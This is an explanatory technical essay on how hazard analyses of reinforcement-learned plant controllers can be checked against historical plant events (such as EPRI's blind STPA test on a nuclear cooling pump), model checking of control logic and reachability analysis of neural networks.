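# Checking hazard analyses of learned plant controllers against simulation, formal proof and operating records

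## What a hazard analysis of a learned controller claims, and how it can be wrong

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could injure people, release something dangerous or wreck equipment, and engineers write it before anything has gone wrong. Safety engineers have had formal methods for writing these lists since the 1940s, and an entry usually leads to something concrete in the design, such as an alarm, an interlock or a test. They developed the methods for machines whose behaviour somebody had specified, but some plants now use machine-learned controllers to operate valves, and nobody has a specification of what these controllers will do. An analyst can still list the hazards, but checking whether the list is correct and complete takes evidence from outside the analysis. That evidence can come from past plant events, mathematical proof, simulation, deliberately introduced faults and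 operating records.

### Control loops and learned controllers

An automatic controller works in a loop. It sends a control action to a process, such as "open this valve", sensors return measurements of the response as feedback, and the controller uses them to pick its next action. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the controller as having two parts: a control algorithm, which turns information into decisions, and a process model, which is the controller's internal representation of the process. In a household thermostat, the process model is a single temperature and the algorithm is "heat below 19 degrees".

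In a learned controller the algorithm came from data or from trial and error, where a conventional controller has one that an engineer wrote down. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error route. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and shifts its rule towards the actions that earn more. The rule, or policy, π assigns an action to each state, and training searches for

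$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, draw attention to what this means for safety: the reward function implicitly defines every objective, safety included. A spill shapes the finished rule only as far as the reward charged for it, and only if spills or near-spills came up in training at all.

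Yokogawa, the vendor, reports in *"A world's first" is now routine* that one such controller has run a real distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Its liquid level depends on two valves that operators set by hand because the plant's existing automation had never been able to control them. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator of the plant. Operators then typed its suggested valve settings into the control system themselves before the controller moved the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022.

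### STPA and HAZOP

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part has broken. Software that meets its requirements can still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method's four steps.

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards: states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings.
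2. Draw the control loops.
3. Go through every control action and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action: the controller does not give the action, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or holds it too long. Every entry must name a context, since opening a train's doors is necessary at a platform and a hazard between stations.
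4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would not take effect.

The second half of step 4 covers cases where a correct command still ends in a hazard because the process does not respond as expected. This half is easy to forget, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes it in its restatement of the method.

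The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the process industries and starts from the design instead of the controller. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) gives the procedure. A team of specialists divides the plant into parts, states what the designer intended for each part as a set of properties (such as flow, pressure and composition), and applies guide words to each property. The basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"; "early", "late", "before" and "after" cover timing and sequence. For example, applying "less" to flow gives low flow, and the team then asks what could cause it and what would follow.

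### A tank with twelve contexts

A buffer tank between two units of a chemical plant serves as an example. The upstream unit sets the rate at which liquid arrives, and the liquid leaves through an outlet valve to a pump. A trained controller reads a level gauge and an inflow meter and moves the outlet valve. An independent switch, the high-level trip, shuts the inlet when the liquid nears the rim, whatever the controller does. (Level control is a natural exercise for learned controllers; Yokogawa's *Optimum Control Realization by Reinforcement Learning* presents an experiment on a three-tank system.) The two hazards are that the tank overflows and that it runs dry while the pump is turning.

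Suppose the analysts decide that three things matter: the level (low, normal or high), the inflow (normal or in surge) and the level sensor (accurate or stuck). These give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts. With four types of unsafe control action, the command "open the outlet valve further" has 48 cells to judge, and closing the valve would need its own table. Here are four of the 48.

| Level | Inflow | Level sensor | "Open the outlet valve further" | Judgement |
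|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | surge | stuck | not given | unsafe: the tank overflows |
| low | normal | true | given | unsafe: the tank runs dry |
| high | surge | true | given late | unsafe after two minutes: the tank overflows |
| high | normal | stuck | held too long | unsafe: the tank runs dry |

The analysis needs to give a time limit for the late command. If six cubic metres of space remain above the high mark and the surge brings in three cubic metres a minute more than the valve lets out, the tank fills in two minutes. In the last row, the valve opened for a good reason, but the reading then froze at "high", so the feedback doesn't show that the tank is emptying.

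"High" in the table means that the liquid level is actually high, whatever the gauge shows. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context is the true state of the plant and that a false reading belongs among the causes. They also keep an entry on the list when a safeguard exists. The trip would probably prevent the overflow in the first row, but the entry stays because STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the trip has failed too.

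In one possible loss scenario for the first row, the gauge jams at mid-scale during a quiet week. A surge then arrives and the level climbs, but the reading stays at mid-scale. The inflow meter registers the surge, but in the training simulator every surge came with a rising level reading, so no reward ever shaped the controller's response to high inflow with a flat level reading. The controller happens to leave the valve where it is, and the tank fills. In the other kind of scenario, the controller commands the valve to open, but the valve stem has seized.

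### Three claims that evidence can test

A finished table like this one makes three different claims, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

**Accuracy of the entries.** For an entry such as "the controller opens the valve while the level is low", a validator will want to know whether this controller can do that and whether doing so empties the tank. Either may be false. Training may have produced a rule that never opens the valve at low level, in which case the plant is guarding against something that cannot occur. Or the outlet may draw from a standpipe that always leaves enough liquid for the pump. Strictly, in STPA the entry means only that the action would lead to the hazard in worst-case surroundings; Leveson and Thomas state that an unsafe control action need not always end in a hazard. So a simulated run in which the level recovers does not refute the entry unless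 the run included the worst case. A single observed instance shows that the controller can produce the action, but no number of runs without it rules the action out.

**Completeness within the model.** A reviewer can check that somebody judged each of the table's 48 cells. The columns are the four types of unsafe control action, which Leveson and Thomas call "provably complete", and the rows are the combinations of the variables' values. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an earlier tutorial, describes a systematic procedure for building such tables. It reports that the procedure's developers "invariably found missing entries" when they applied it to tables that had relied on expert review. Software can now do much of the listing, but people still judge the cells, and according to the *Primer*, a misjudged cell is a more likely error than a forgotten condition.

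In the tank, "held too long" can be unsafe even when the level is high, a surge is under way and the sensor reads correctly. The surge can end in seconds, and if the controller then keeps the valve wide open, the tank runs dry. An analyst might miss this and mark the case safe because the surge keeps the tank full. Shortcuts in the analysis can spread a mistake like this across several contexts. In its train-door example, *An STPA Primer* shrinks a table of 16 combinations to six rows by writing "doesn't matter" where a variable seems irrelevant. One of those rows stands for eight contexts, so a mistake in it is repeated in all eight.

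Loss scenarios have no comparable grid, so an analysis can have a full table of unsafe control actions but an incomplete account of their causes. The *Primer* acknowledges that finding causes takes the most thought and experience and has the least guidance. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

**Completeness in the plant.** Suppose a trace of detergent gets into the feed and the liquid foams. The gauge weighs the liquid above it, and foam weighs almost nothing, so the reading stays near normal while foam rises to the rim and spills. The sensor is not stuck, and the inflow is normal. All 48 judgements may be correct, but none of them covers this event because nobody included foaming as a variable. The trip may not help either, if its switch responds only to liquid.

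Adding a yes-or-no variable for foaming doubles the table to 24 contexts and 96 cells, and each further two-valued variable doubles it again, so analysts always have a reason to leave variables out. They can also include a variable but miss one of its values. *An STPA Primer* gives the example of a door listed only as "open" or "closed", which omits a partly open door. Listing a gauge only as "true" or "stuck" has the same defect, because it omits a gauge that reads ten per cent low.

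A HAZOP team might have caught the foam, because applying the guide word "as well as" to the composition of the feed prompts the team to consider contaminants. That works only if the team had listed composition as a property of the tank. Under the IEC standard, the properties must cover every aspect of the design intent, and the value of a study depends on how complete and accurate the design description is. Each of the two methods can catch some of the other's omissions, but neither has an internal check that would reveal a variable missing from both.

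### What training changes

All of this applies to conventional controllers as well. Training makes it worse, mostly by damaging the evidence that analysts would otherwise use.

When a controller follows an engineer's rule such as "open fully above 80 per cent", anyone who doubts an entry in the hazard analysis can read the rule and see what happens when the level is high. A neural network gives them a large set of fitted numbers to read instead. Senczyszyn and colleagues observe that STPA assumes analysts can identify individual control actions and their contexts, but a neural network's decision logic is spread across the network, so their adaptation of the method relies on experiments. Some tools try to explain a network's decisions, but *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight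 partner agencies, calls it an open question whether they would be adequate for industrial control.

Experience with human operators is a poor substitute for reading the rule. Staff told Yokogawa that during the 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it did things with the valves "that they had not thought of". An analyst who fills in the tank table by imagining what a sensible operator would do can be surprised in the same way. With a learned rule, testing one situation in a cell of the table also gives little evidence about the other situations in that cell. The cell "Level high, inflow surge" groups situations that are equally dangerous for the tank, but a learned rule may open the valve at 85 per cent full and leave it alone at 88.

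Leveson and Thomas list the ways a control algorithm can be at fault: someone implemented the specified algorithm badly, the specification was flawed, or the algorithm became inadequate as things changed. Nobody specified a learned algorithm, so the search for causes also has to move back to the reward, the simulator or the training data. Analysts have seldom done this. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts, and only two of them modelled the development process as well as operation. STPA does seem able to cover these causes. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three cases, one of them a reinforcement-learning controller for insulin doses, and found that the steps carried over but needed adapting to the opacity of the models.

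A hazard analysis can also become wrong through drift. A learned rule is reliable, at best, for the kind of inputs its training contained, and plants change. CISA describes models losing accuracy as they meet data that the original training did not represent, and names altered production processes as one cause. If the unit upstream of the tank raises its throughput by a third, an inflow that used to be a surge becomes normal, and a controller that always opened the valve in time may now open it late. The table may need no changes, but the evidence that the controller stays out of the dangerous cells is out of date.

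Retraining is the obvious remedy, and CISA advises operators to update and validate their models regularly, but a retrained controller is no longer the one the analysts examined. At Yokkaichi a new version of the controller took over in April 2022, within weeks of the trial, and plant staff later told Yokogawa that they were building another. Qi and colleagues draw the life cycle of a learned system as a spiral, in which data from one model's operation can be used to train the next. Reviews under existing rules may miss these changes. The IEC standard calls for regular reviews to check whether the design intent or the hazards have changed, but retraining a controller doesn't alter the tank, the piping drawings or the stated intent.

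Some of the earlier analysis still holds after retraining. An open valve still empties a low tank, because that depends on the pipes and liquid, not the controller. But a finding that the controller never opens the valve at low level is no longer supported, because every test behind it was of the old version. The list of variables, including foaming, usually still applies unless the new version takes in another measurement. If it now reads the outdoor temperature, for example, a faulty thermometer can cause it to move the outlet valve, and the old table has no row for that.

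## Testing the methods against plant events that had already happened

A spill would reveal that foaming is missing from the buffer tank's table, but nothing in the table itself does. Past events can test a whole method of hazard analysis in the same way. The tester picks an event whose cause investigators already know, gives the design to analysts who have not heard of the event, and checks whether their analysis includes the cause. Evidence of this kind is scarce. According to the *STPA Primer*, which advocates a rival method, few of the traditional techniques have ever been scientifically evaluated, although most are more than 50 years old.

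The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electric utilities, compared six methods on real events in nuclear plants. *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) is the transcript of a September 2013 meeting where EPRI's project team described the work to a subcommittee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Ray Torok, the project manager, said the study was prompted by cases in which a utility analysed a new digital system, installed it and ran it for a year without trouble, and then the system tripped the plant. The utility would then find a failure mode that its analysis had missed or misunderstood. In other cases, every component worked correctly but the system as a whole did the wrong thing.

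Nuclear plants mostly relied on design failure modes and effects analysis (design FMEA), which assumes that one part fails and traces the effects upwards. EPRI examined five other methods alongside it. A functional FMEA starts from a task the plant must perform, such as injecting water, and asks how it could go wrong. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The other three were HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis. The team thought purpose graph analysis was the furthest from practical use and did not present it.

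### A cooling pump that switched itself off

The first event involved the emergency cooling of a boiling-water reactor. High-pressure coolant injection (HPCI) and the smaller reactor core isolation cooling (RCIC) system each use a steam turbine to drive a pump that forces water into the reactor. EPRI's example, HPCI/RCIC, represents either system.

Steam reaches the turbine through three valves in a row. The steam admission valve opens when the reactor needs water, and the trip and throttle valve is normally open. A digital flow controller moves the third, the governor valve, to set the turbine's speed. The controller starts work only when a switch on the admission valve sends it an enable signal, once that valve is 17 per cent open. If the turbine reaches 1,000 rpm before the signal arrives, the software closes the governor valve to protect the turbine against steam leaking past the admission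 valve.

Bruce Geddes, a consultant on the project, took the subcommittee through what happened during a routine test.

1. The admission valve was shut but leaking, and the steam kept the turbine turning at about 700 rpm.
2. The software returns the governor valve to its closed starting position only when the turbine slows to about 100 rpm. The turbine was well above that, so the valve stayed wide open. The control room displays water flow but not turbine speed, and the operators did not know.
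3. The operators pressed the button that simulates a demand for water. The admission valve began to open, and the turbine sped up from its rolling start.
4. The turbine reached 1,000 rpm before the admission valve was 17 per cent open. The enable signal had not arrived, so the software closed the governor valve and the pump stopped.

The operators tried two or three times, with the same result. The turbine cannot reach 1,000 rpm from a standstill before the enable signal arrives, so the flaw normally stays hidden. The plant fixed this by bypassing the switch, so a demand for water now enables the controller immediately.

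Geddes presented this as an event in which everything worked as designed. Dennis Bley, a member of the subcommittee, objected, "Except for the steam admission valve." John Thomas of MIT, who was on EPRI's team, answered that the designers knew valves leak, and that the surprise was that the logic shut the system off when one did. Bley has a point, but the pump would have run despite the leak if the enable signal had come sooner.

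### The blind test of STPA

Thomas had just finished a doctorate on hazard analysis, and Torok introduced him as one of the world's experts on STPA. Geddes gave him and another MIT researcher, Blandine Antoine, a block diagram of the cooling system without telling them what had happened. About three days later, they returned a list of things that could make it go wrong. Geddes stopped them on a conference call because the list included the cause the plant had reported, an enable signal that came too late.

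Two analysts took part, at least one of them a leading expert in the method, and Geddes both set the test and judged the result. He did not describe any rule, fixed in advance, for what would count as finding the cause. He also did not say how long the list was, only that it held more than the item he recognised.

EPRI's worked example shows how STPA leads to such an entry. For the command "open the governor valve further", the table combined the plant's condition (normal or accident), the valve's position, the turbine's speed and the water flow (three values each), and the enable signal (present or absent). This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations for each type of unsafe control action, though Thomas said that removing irrelevant variables reduces the table to about seven rows. The late signal came from the next step, in which the analysts check each part of the control loop for possible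 causes of the unsafe action. Delayed feedback is one of the standard prompts, and the enable signal is feedback from the admission valve. The example covers one of the four control actions in the diagram because the team wanted only to demonstrate the method.

In his slides *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, Thomas reprints part of the findings under a heading stating that STPA "identified the problem". The extract lists an enable signal that arrives before there is a valid demand and one that arrives during a demand but too late. The late signal matches the event. According to the extract, it could be late because the switch is misaligned or set too high, the admission valve opens too slowly, or the command to open that valve is itself late.

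The match is only partial, though. The extract lists the late signal under the command to open the governor valve further when the turbine is already too fast, but in the actual event the controller closed the valve when it should have been feeding the turbine. No entry in the extract mentions a turbine that is already turning, or a race between the enable signal and the 1,000 rpm limit. (The analysts did allow for faulty valves. Geddes recalled Thomas insisting on a combination that Geddes thought impossible, low turbine speed with high flow, because things break and valves leak.) Removing the delay described in the entry would have prevented the shutdown, which is a good reason to count the entry as a find. But an engineer who read it could have checked only that the switch was aligned and the valve opened on time, which would have left the flaw in place.

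### How the other methods fared

In NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Joint Digital Instrumentation and Control Materials Structures* (2023), Matt Gibson of EPRI described the whole comparison as a blind study. In the 2013 transcript, only the STPA trial on the cooling pump fits that description. According to Geddes, members of the project team did much of the work for the other methods, sometimes looking for an event they already knew about.

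Geddes told the subcommittee that neither a design FMEA nor a fault tree would reveal why the cooling pump stopped. His claim about the fault tree is hard to judge, because the team followed the tree only as far as the governor valve and then suggested switching to another method.

The older methods did better on a second event, in a plant's circulating water system. The plant needed four of this system's pumps to cool the condenser at full power. Technicians replacing a failed communication module in a control cabinet dropped a screw. It shorted the backplane (the board that the modules plug into) and disabled a second module, and one half of the control system lost contact with the other. The valves at the pump outlets close by default when they lose their signal, so too few pumps were left and the plant tripped.

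The team's design FMEA had not listed a failed backplane, although the people doing it had about 30 years of experience. The fault tree showed that losing certain pairs of control components would stop too many pumps. This surprised Dave Blanchard, the team's specialist in risk methods, because the system had so much redundancy. The team then used HAZOP to find how both components of a pair could fail at once. Asking what would happen with no carrier signal between the modules led them to the backplane. For the HAZOP, they needed a trained facilitator from Rolls-Royce, who walked them through the method at least twice.

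John Stetkar, another member of the subcommittee, noticed that the FMEA considered failures of the controller in service but assumed that the standby would take over. He blamed this on the person applying the method, not on FMEA itself. Because the team tried each method only once on each event, nobody can tell how much of any result, good or bad, is due to the method and how much to the people using it. Stetkar also found that the team's published table omitted the case of an outlet valve that opens when it should stay shut. Blanchard believed that the fault tree had included this case and could not say why the table left it out.

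### How much one success is worth

EPRI's conclusion was more cautious than Thomas's heading. Blanchard told the 2013 meeting that it was not clear that any one method could be both complete and affordable. He proposed combining methods, for example by using a fault tree down to the level of pumps and valves and then STPA inside the digital system. In 2014 EPRI reported that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several, according to the summary by Antonescu and Lai (2015) in *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee*. The positions of Thomas and EPRI are compatible, since a method can find the flaw in one event and still be insufficient for a whole plant.

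Stetkar called STPA "nothing more than a truth table" and said that a person still has to judge every combination and will lose interest long before finishing a large table. He also said that designers of emergency diesel generators had bypassed this kind of protective trip 50 years earlier. If so, an experienced engineer might have caught the flaw without STPA, and the test was easier than it looks. Thomas replied that the table is only half of the method, and that its purpose is to help an expert avoid missing things. The designers of this controller did miss the flaw, which supports his argument.

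STPA does not seem to need a specialist of Thomas's standing. After seminars and workshops, the NRC reported that its own staff could use the method to find real flaws in control system designs. This does not show how many flaws they missed.

EPRI has since built STPA into a larger method called HAZCADS, and Gibson told the NRC subcommittee in 2023 that EPRI tests it in the same way. Teams who do not know about an event receive the technical data that the original designers would have had. He put the success rate at "pretty close" to 100 per cent and credited the structure of the method. He said another organisation's best people had spent three weeks brainstorming and still missed problems.

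Gibson attached no number of events to that rate, and the number matters a great deal. Suppose a method finds the cause of a randomly chosen event with probability p, and it succeeds in all n of its trials. The lowest value of p that the results leave plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a method finds the cause in every trial, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 0.05 after one trial, 0.74 after ten and 0.95 after 59. The cooling-pump test alone is therefore compatible with a method that finds such causes one time in twenty. These bounds assume a fair sample of what can go wrong, but the events are more likely a sample of failures that happened often or visibly enough for somebody to investigate.

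A hit rate also doesn't account for the length of the list. Thomas's extract lists 14 specific causes of one unsafe control action under a single heading, problems with feedback. An analyst who writes down every way every signal could be absent, late or wrong will include the causes of many future accidents, but the plant's engineers then have to decide which entries deserve a design change. A fair score would include how many entries the team produced and how many proved real on inspection.

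The bigger limitation is that the test only checks whether analysts find one known flaw. If the cooling system had ten others and the analysts had missed them all, Geddes would still have stopped the call and declared a success. Estimating how many flaws analysts miss requires a different design, such as comparing the lists of two independent teams.

The diagram may have helped too. Geddes knew the cause when he gave the analysts the diagram, which showed the admission valve, its switch and the enable signal. For the tank, the equivalent would be a drawing with a foam detector already marked. The test is therefore better evidence of whether analysts can work through a given model than of whether they would have put the right things into it. The HAZCADS trials, as Gibson describes them, provide stronger evidence on this point because the teams get the ordinary design data.

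An investigator can rule out tailored drawings and leaked answers by using an analysis that engineers wrote before the accident. At a chemical plant, for instance, the investigator could take the HAZOP on file, list the causes of the later accident and count the share that the HAZOP had named. The result would probably understate how many hazards HAZOPs find, however. When a HAZOP identifies a hazard and the plant installs a good safeguard, there is often no accident to count, so hazards that the team missed are overrepresented among the accidents that do happen.

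Both of EPRI's events involved conventional digital control, so only part of the result carries over to learned controllers. An analyst who suspected a late enable signal could have compared the 1,000 rpm limit and the 17 per cent switch on paper. With a learned controller, blind analysts could still list "closes the governor valve during a demand" as an unsafe control action, but they would have to run the controller to find out when it happens. The tester would also have to supply the version in service on the day of the event.

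## Formal proof by model checking and reachability analysis

A proof can show that a trained controller never takes an unsafe action in a mathematical model of the controller and its plant. Test runs can't show this, however many there are. Of the three claims that a hazard analysis makes, a proof can settle whether an entry is accurate in the model, and it can help check completeness within the model. It can't reveal that the model lacks a variable such as foaming.

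Engineers use two main techniques for formal proof. In model checking, a program searches every behaviour of a model for one that breaks a stated rule. This works well for hand-written logic. Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state a system can reach from given starting states. It suits neural networks that control continuous quantities such as level or speed.

### From a table entry to a rule

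Before a program can check an unsafe control action, somebody has to write it as a formula. The usual language is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The model moves in steps, and G p means that p is true at every step, X p at the next step, F p at some future step, and O p now or at some earlier step. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) proposes a way to translate STPA's unsafe control actions into this logic.

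For the buffer tank, let "high" mean that the level is above the high mark and "open" mean that the controller is commanding the outlet valve wide open. The rule that the valve must open within k steps of a high level is then

$$G\,\big(\text{high} \rightarrow (\text{open} \lor X\,\text{open} \lor XX\,\text{open} \lor \dots \lor X^k\,\text{open})\big)$$

The number k comes from the time limit in the hazard analysis. The tank has room for two minutes of surge, which is 12 steps for a controller that acts every ten seconds. So k must be below 12, and lower still if the valve is slow. The other types of unsafe control action have their own rules.

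| Unsafe control action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Valve opened at low level | G ¬(low ∧ open) |
| Valve not opened at high level in a surge | G ((high ∧ surge) → F open) |
| Valve opened too late | the rule above |
| Valve held open too long | G (¬high → (p ∨ X p ∨ … ∨ Xᵐ p)), where p is "not open, or high again" |

Small choices in the wording of a rule matter. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so for a tank that fills in two minutes, the second rule is of little use without the deadline in the third. The standard pattern for a delayed response in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, 2021) requires the response exactly k steps after the request, so a rule copied from it would ignore everything the valve did before then. The "within k" rule is also too weak on its own. With k = 6, a controller that opens the valve for one step in every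 seven always satisfies the rule, but the tank can still overflow. It is safest to check the hazard directly too, with the rule "the tank never overflows", but that requires a model of the tank as well as the controller.

### Searching every behaviour

Suppose the controller follows a written rule, "open the valve wide when the gauge reads high". A small model could track the true level (three values), the gauge reading (three values), the inflow, the condition of the gauge and the valve (two values each). That makes at most 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, plus a counter for the deadline. The model checker starts from the permitted initial states, works out every state that can follow, and continues until nothing new turns up. If some path breaks the rule, it prints that path as a counterexample. Here is one for the late-opening rule:

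1. The level is normal, the gauge works and the valve is not wide open.
2. The gauge jams at "normal".
3. A surge begins.
4. The level rises to high. The gauge still reads "normal", so the controller leaves the valve alone.
5. Nothing changes for k more steps, and the rule fails.

This path is the outline of a loss scenario, close to the one the analysts devised for the first row of the tank's table. The analysts still have to explain why a gauge would jam. The search found the path only because the model allowed the gauge to jam.

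Kwon and Kwon (2023), in *Formal Verification of STPA with Model Checking*, apply model checking to the last step of STPA. They write each unsafe control action as a rule, check a model of the control algorithm against it, use any counterexample as a risk scenario, correct the algorithm and check again. They tried the model checkers NuSMV, which counts steps, and UPPAAL, which has clocks. Their test cases were an interlock that cuts high-voltage power when somebody opens a door, and a car's auto-hold, which keeps a stopped car still after the driver releases the brake pedal. Auto-hold had 16 constraints, and they could write 12 of them for NuSMV and 13 for UPPAAL. They left two out as abnormal situations that did not fit a model of the control algorithm.

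Kwon and Kwon report that counterexamples helped them correct early versions of the models, but they don't show any of them, and every result they report for a rule is "true". The paper is therefore stronger evidence that analysts can translate unsafe control actions into rules than that the search finds scenarios the analysts would have missed.

Some of those passes also provide no evidence that the model is safe. The interlock's timing rule is meant to catch a controller that waits too long to cut the power. As printed, it forbids the door to be open while a clock reads both less than 3 and more than 5, which is impossible, so the rule passes on any model. Three of the auto-hold rules for NuSMV lack the G operator, so NuSMV tests them only at the first step. Another interlock rule seems to be reversed, because while the door is open it forbids every action except switching the power on.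 That one may be a misprint, since it should fail in any model where somebody closes an open door. An analyst can catch most such errors with little effort by adding a fault to the model and checking whether the rule then fails.

### Sixty-six flaws in Finnish nuclear projects

The most substantial record of model checking on real control systems comes from Finland. VTT, a state-owned research centre, has checked the control logic of nuclear plants there since 2008, working on the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the replacement of control systems at Loviisa and the planned Hanhikivi 1 plant. Pakonen (2021), in *Model-checking I&C logics*, counts 66 confirmed design issues by 2020, some of which led to redesign. (I&C is instrumentation and control.)

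In 22 of the 66 issues, the flaw could cause spurious actuation, meaning that a system acts when it shouldn't. Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman had earlier counted 21 such issues, 37 per cent of the total at that time. Exact timing, down to milliseconds, was a factor in 20 issues, and badly timed or improper operator actions were a factor in 18. Eight came from several systems interacting, and in five the logic froze permanently in one state. These groups overlap. VTT's own ratings of the possible effects ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function.

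One of Pakonen's examples, simplified to hide its origin, concerns a safety function that uses a high set point while the temperature is high and a low one afterwards. Once the temperature is back to normal, the operator should be able to reset the set point to the low value. VTT wrote this requirement as

$$G\big((\text{actuate} \land \text{high set point} \land \lnot\text{reset}) \land X(\text{normal temp} \land \text{reset}) \rightarrow X\,\text{low set point}\big)$$

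NuSMV found a counterexample in which the operator presses reset too early, while the temperature is still high. When the temperature returns to normal, the reset and temperature signals together cancel an internal signal called "allow", which the logic needs to switch to the low set point. The high set point then stays until the temperature has dropped much further, to the "low" range. Each part of this logic looks sensible, and an engineer would have to think of testing a premature button press to discover the problem.

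The original design spread the logic over several functions with a total of 56 blocks. The model had about 6.6 × 10¹³ reachable states, but NuSMV checked each rule in 5 to 15 seconds because it represents whole sets of states as Boolean formulas instead of listing them one by one. VTT's analyst found the problem while checking a different requirement, so a rule can expose flaws it was not written to detect.

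Some of the systems had already gone through basic verification and testing. Finland's nuclear regulator, which commissioned the Olkiluoto work, told Pakonen that the method finds defects that test rigs and plant simulators may miss because they can cover only a limited number of signal and timing combinations.

To check for spurious actuation, an analyst can reverse a requirement, so that "a request leads to a response" becomes "a response implies a request". Pakonen and colleagues observe that requirement documents usually omit such statements because they seem self-evident. STPA's column for actions that are unsafe when given is a ready source of them. But one general version, G (response → O request), accepts any response after a single request at any time in the past. In the tank, "the valve opens only if the level has been high" would allow the controller to open the valve at any time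 after the first high level. Pakonen and colleagues give a stricter formula that requires a new request after each finished response.

VTT's proofs cover the control logic, which is not enough to show that the plant is safe. The models leave out the plant, so input signals can change in any way, including ways that are physically impossible. An analyst must therefore judge whether a counterexample could really happen. Pakonen and colleagues prefer this to adding a plant model, which might accidentally remove behaviour that matters for safety. The customer projects also assumed that the logic's hardware never failed, though VTT later added single hardware failures to the same models with a negligible increase in computing time.

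Pakonen does not compare the 66 issues with the plants' hazard analyses, so it is unknown how many those analyses had already identified. There is also no estimate of how many flaws the search missed. The types of issue are still informative, because they include premature button presses, signals that race each other and systems that interfere. STPA looks for these causes, and an analysis of failed components can easily miss them. However, none of the 66 issues involved a learned controller. All were in conventional logic, in diagrams that engineers had drawn from blocks with known behaviour.

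### FASR and what "complete" means

Model checking starts from rules that somebody has already derived from the table. *FASR* (Formalizing and Automating STPA with Robustness), a paper from May 2026, describes a tool that produces the table's entries and offers "automated, complete identification" of unsafe control actions.

The engine underneath is a program that Zhang, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Fortis*, designed to find out how much misbehaviour a system can tolerate. It takes a model of the system M, a model of its normal environment E and a safety property P. Ordinary model checking asks whether M keeps to P as long as the environment behaves normally. Fortis first calculates the largest set of environment behaviours under which P still holds, which the paper calls the weakest assumption W. The deviations that the system tolerates are then

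$$\Delta = \text{beh}(W) \setminus \text{beh}(E)$$

where beh is the set of all sequences of actions that a model allows. Anything outside W breaks the safety property. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the system is a radiation therapy machine and the environment is its operator. The operator selects X-rays by mistake, goes back, selects the much weaker electron beam, confirms and fires. If the machine is still switching modes at that moment, it can deliver the X-ray beam without the device that spreads it, and the patient gets an overdose.

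Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025) defines unsafe control actions as undesirable deviations in the controller's actions, so the controller appears to take the place of the operator in the radiation example. The paper describes a tool whose users draw the critical parts of their system in SysML, an engineering modelling language. The tool translates the drawing into a formal language, runs Fortis, sorts the results into STPA's types and returns them to the drawing program.

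CMU SEI's published *FASR* code includes a water tank with a pump. In the safe sequence, the controller turns the pump on, waits twice and turns it off. In the unsafe sequence, it waits a third time instead of turning the pump off. A classifier compares the two sequences and prints a "not providing" entry with the action "turn pump off" and the context "pump turned on, wait, wait". Contexts in this form record the order of events, unlike the 12 contexts in the buffer tank's table.

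"Complete" is therefore relative to three things that people supply: the model of the plant, the controller's normal behaviour and the safety property. If the property for the buffer tank mentions only overflow, the tool need not list any action that runs the tank dry. If foaming is not in the model, no deviation will involve foam. *FSTPA-I*, an early formal version of STPA from 2013, also depended on what people supplied, because the engineer had to specify the state variables and their possible values. Carnegie Mellon's own page makes a weaker claim than the paper, that the tool "partially" automates STPA.

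The paper demonstrates the tool on an aircraft's braking system control unit and reports a study with nine users, most of whom found it a useful aid. Users' opinions don't measure how many unsafe actions the tool finds that a careful analyst would miss. Measuring that would require comparing the tool's results with lists made by hand, ideally for a system with known flaws, as in EPRI's cooling-pump test.

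This approach is attractive for a learned controller because the search requires the controller's intended behaviour, not its trained rule, and so could fill in the table before training begins. Checking whether the trained controller ever takes one of the listed actions, however, requires analysing the network itself.

### Reachability analysis of neural networks

A neural network that reads a level of 5.31 metres and answers with a valve position has no short list of states to search. Reachability analysis works with sets of values instead. The plant follows a differential equation, and the network N sets a new control action at each sampling time:

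$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad u(t) = N(x(t_i)) \ \text{ for } t_i \le t < t_{i+1}$$

The tool takes a set of starting states, calculates a set that contains all the network's possible outputs, advances the plant model by one control period for all those states and outputs together, and repeats. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that model, those starting states and that length of time.

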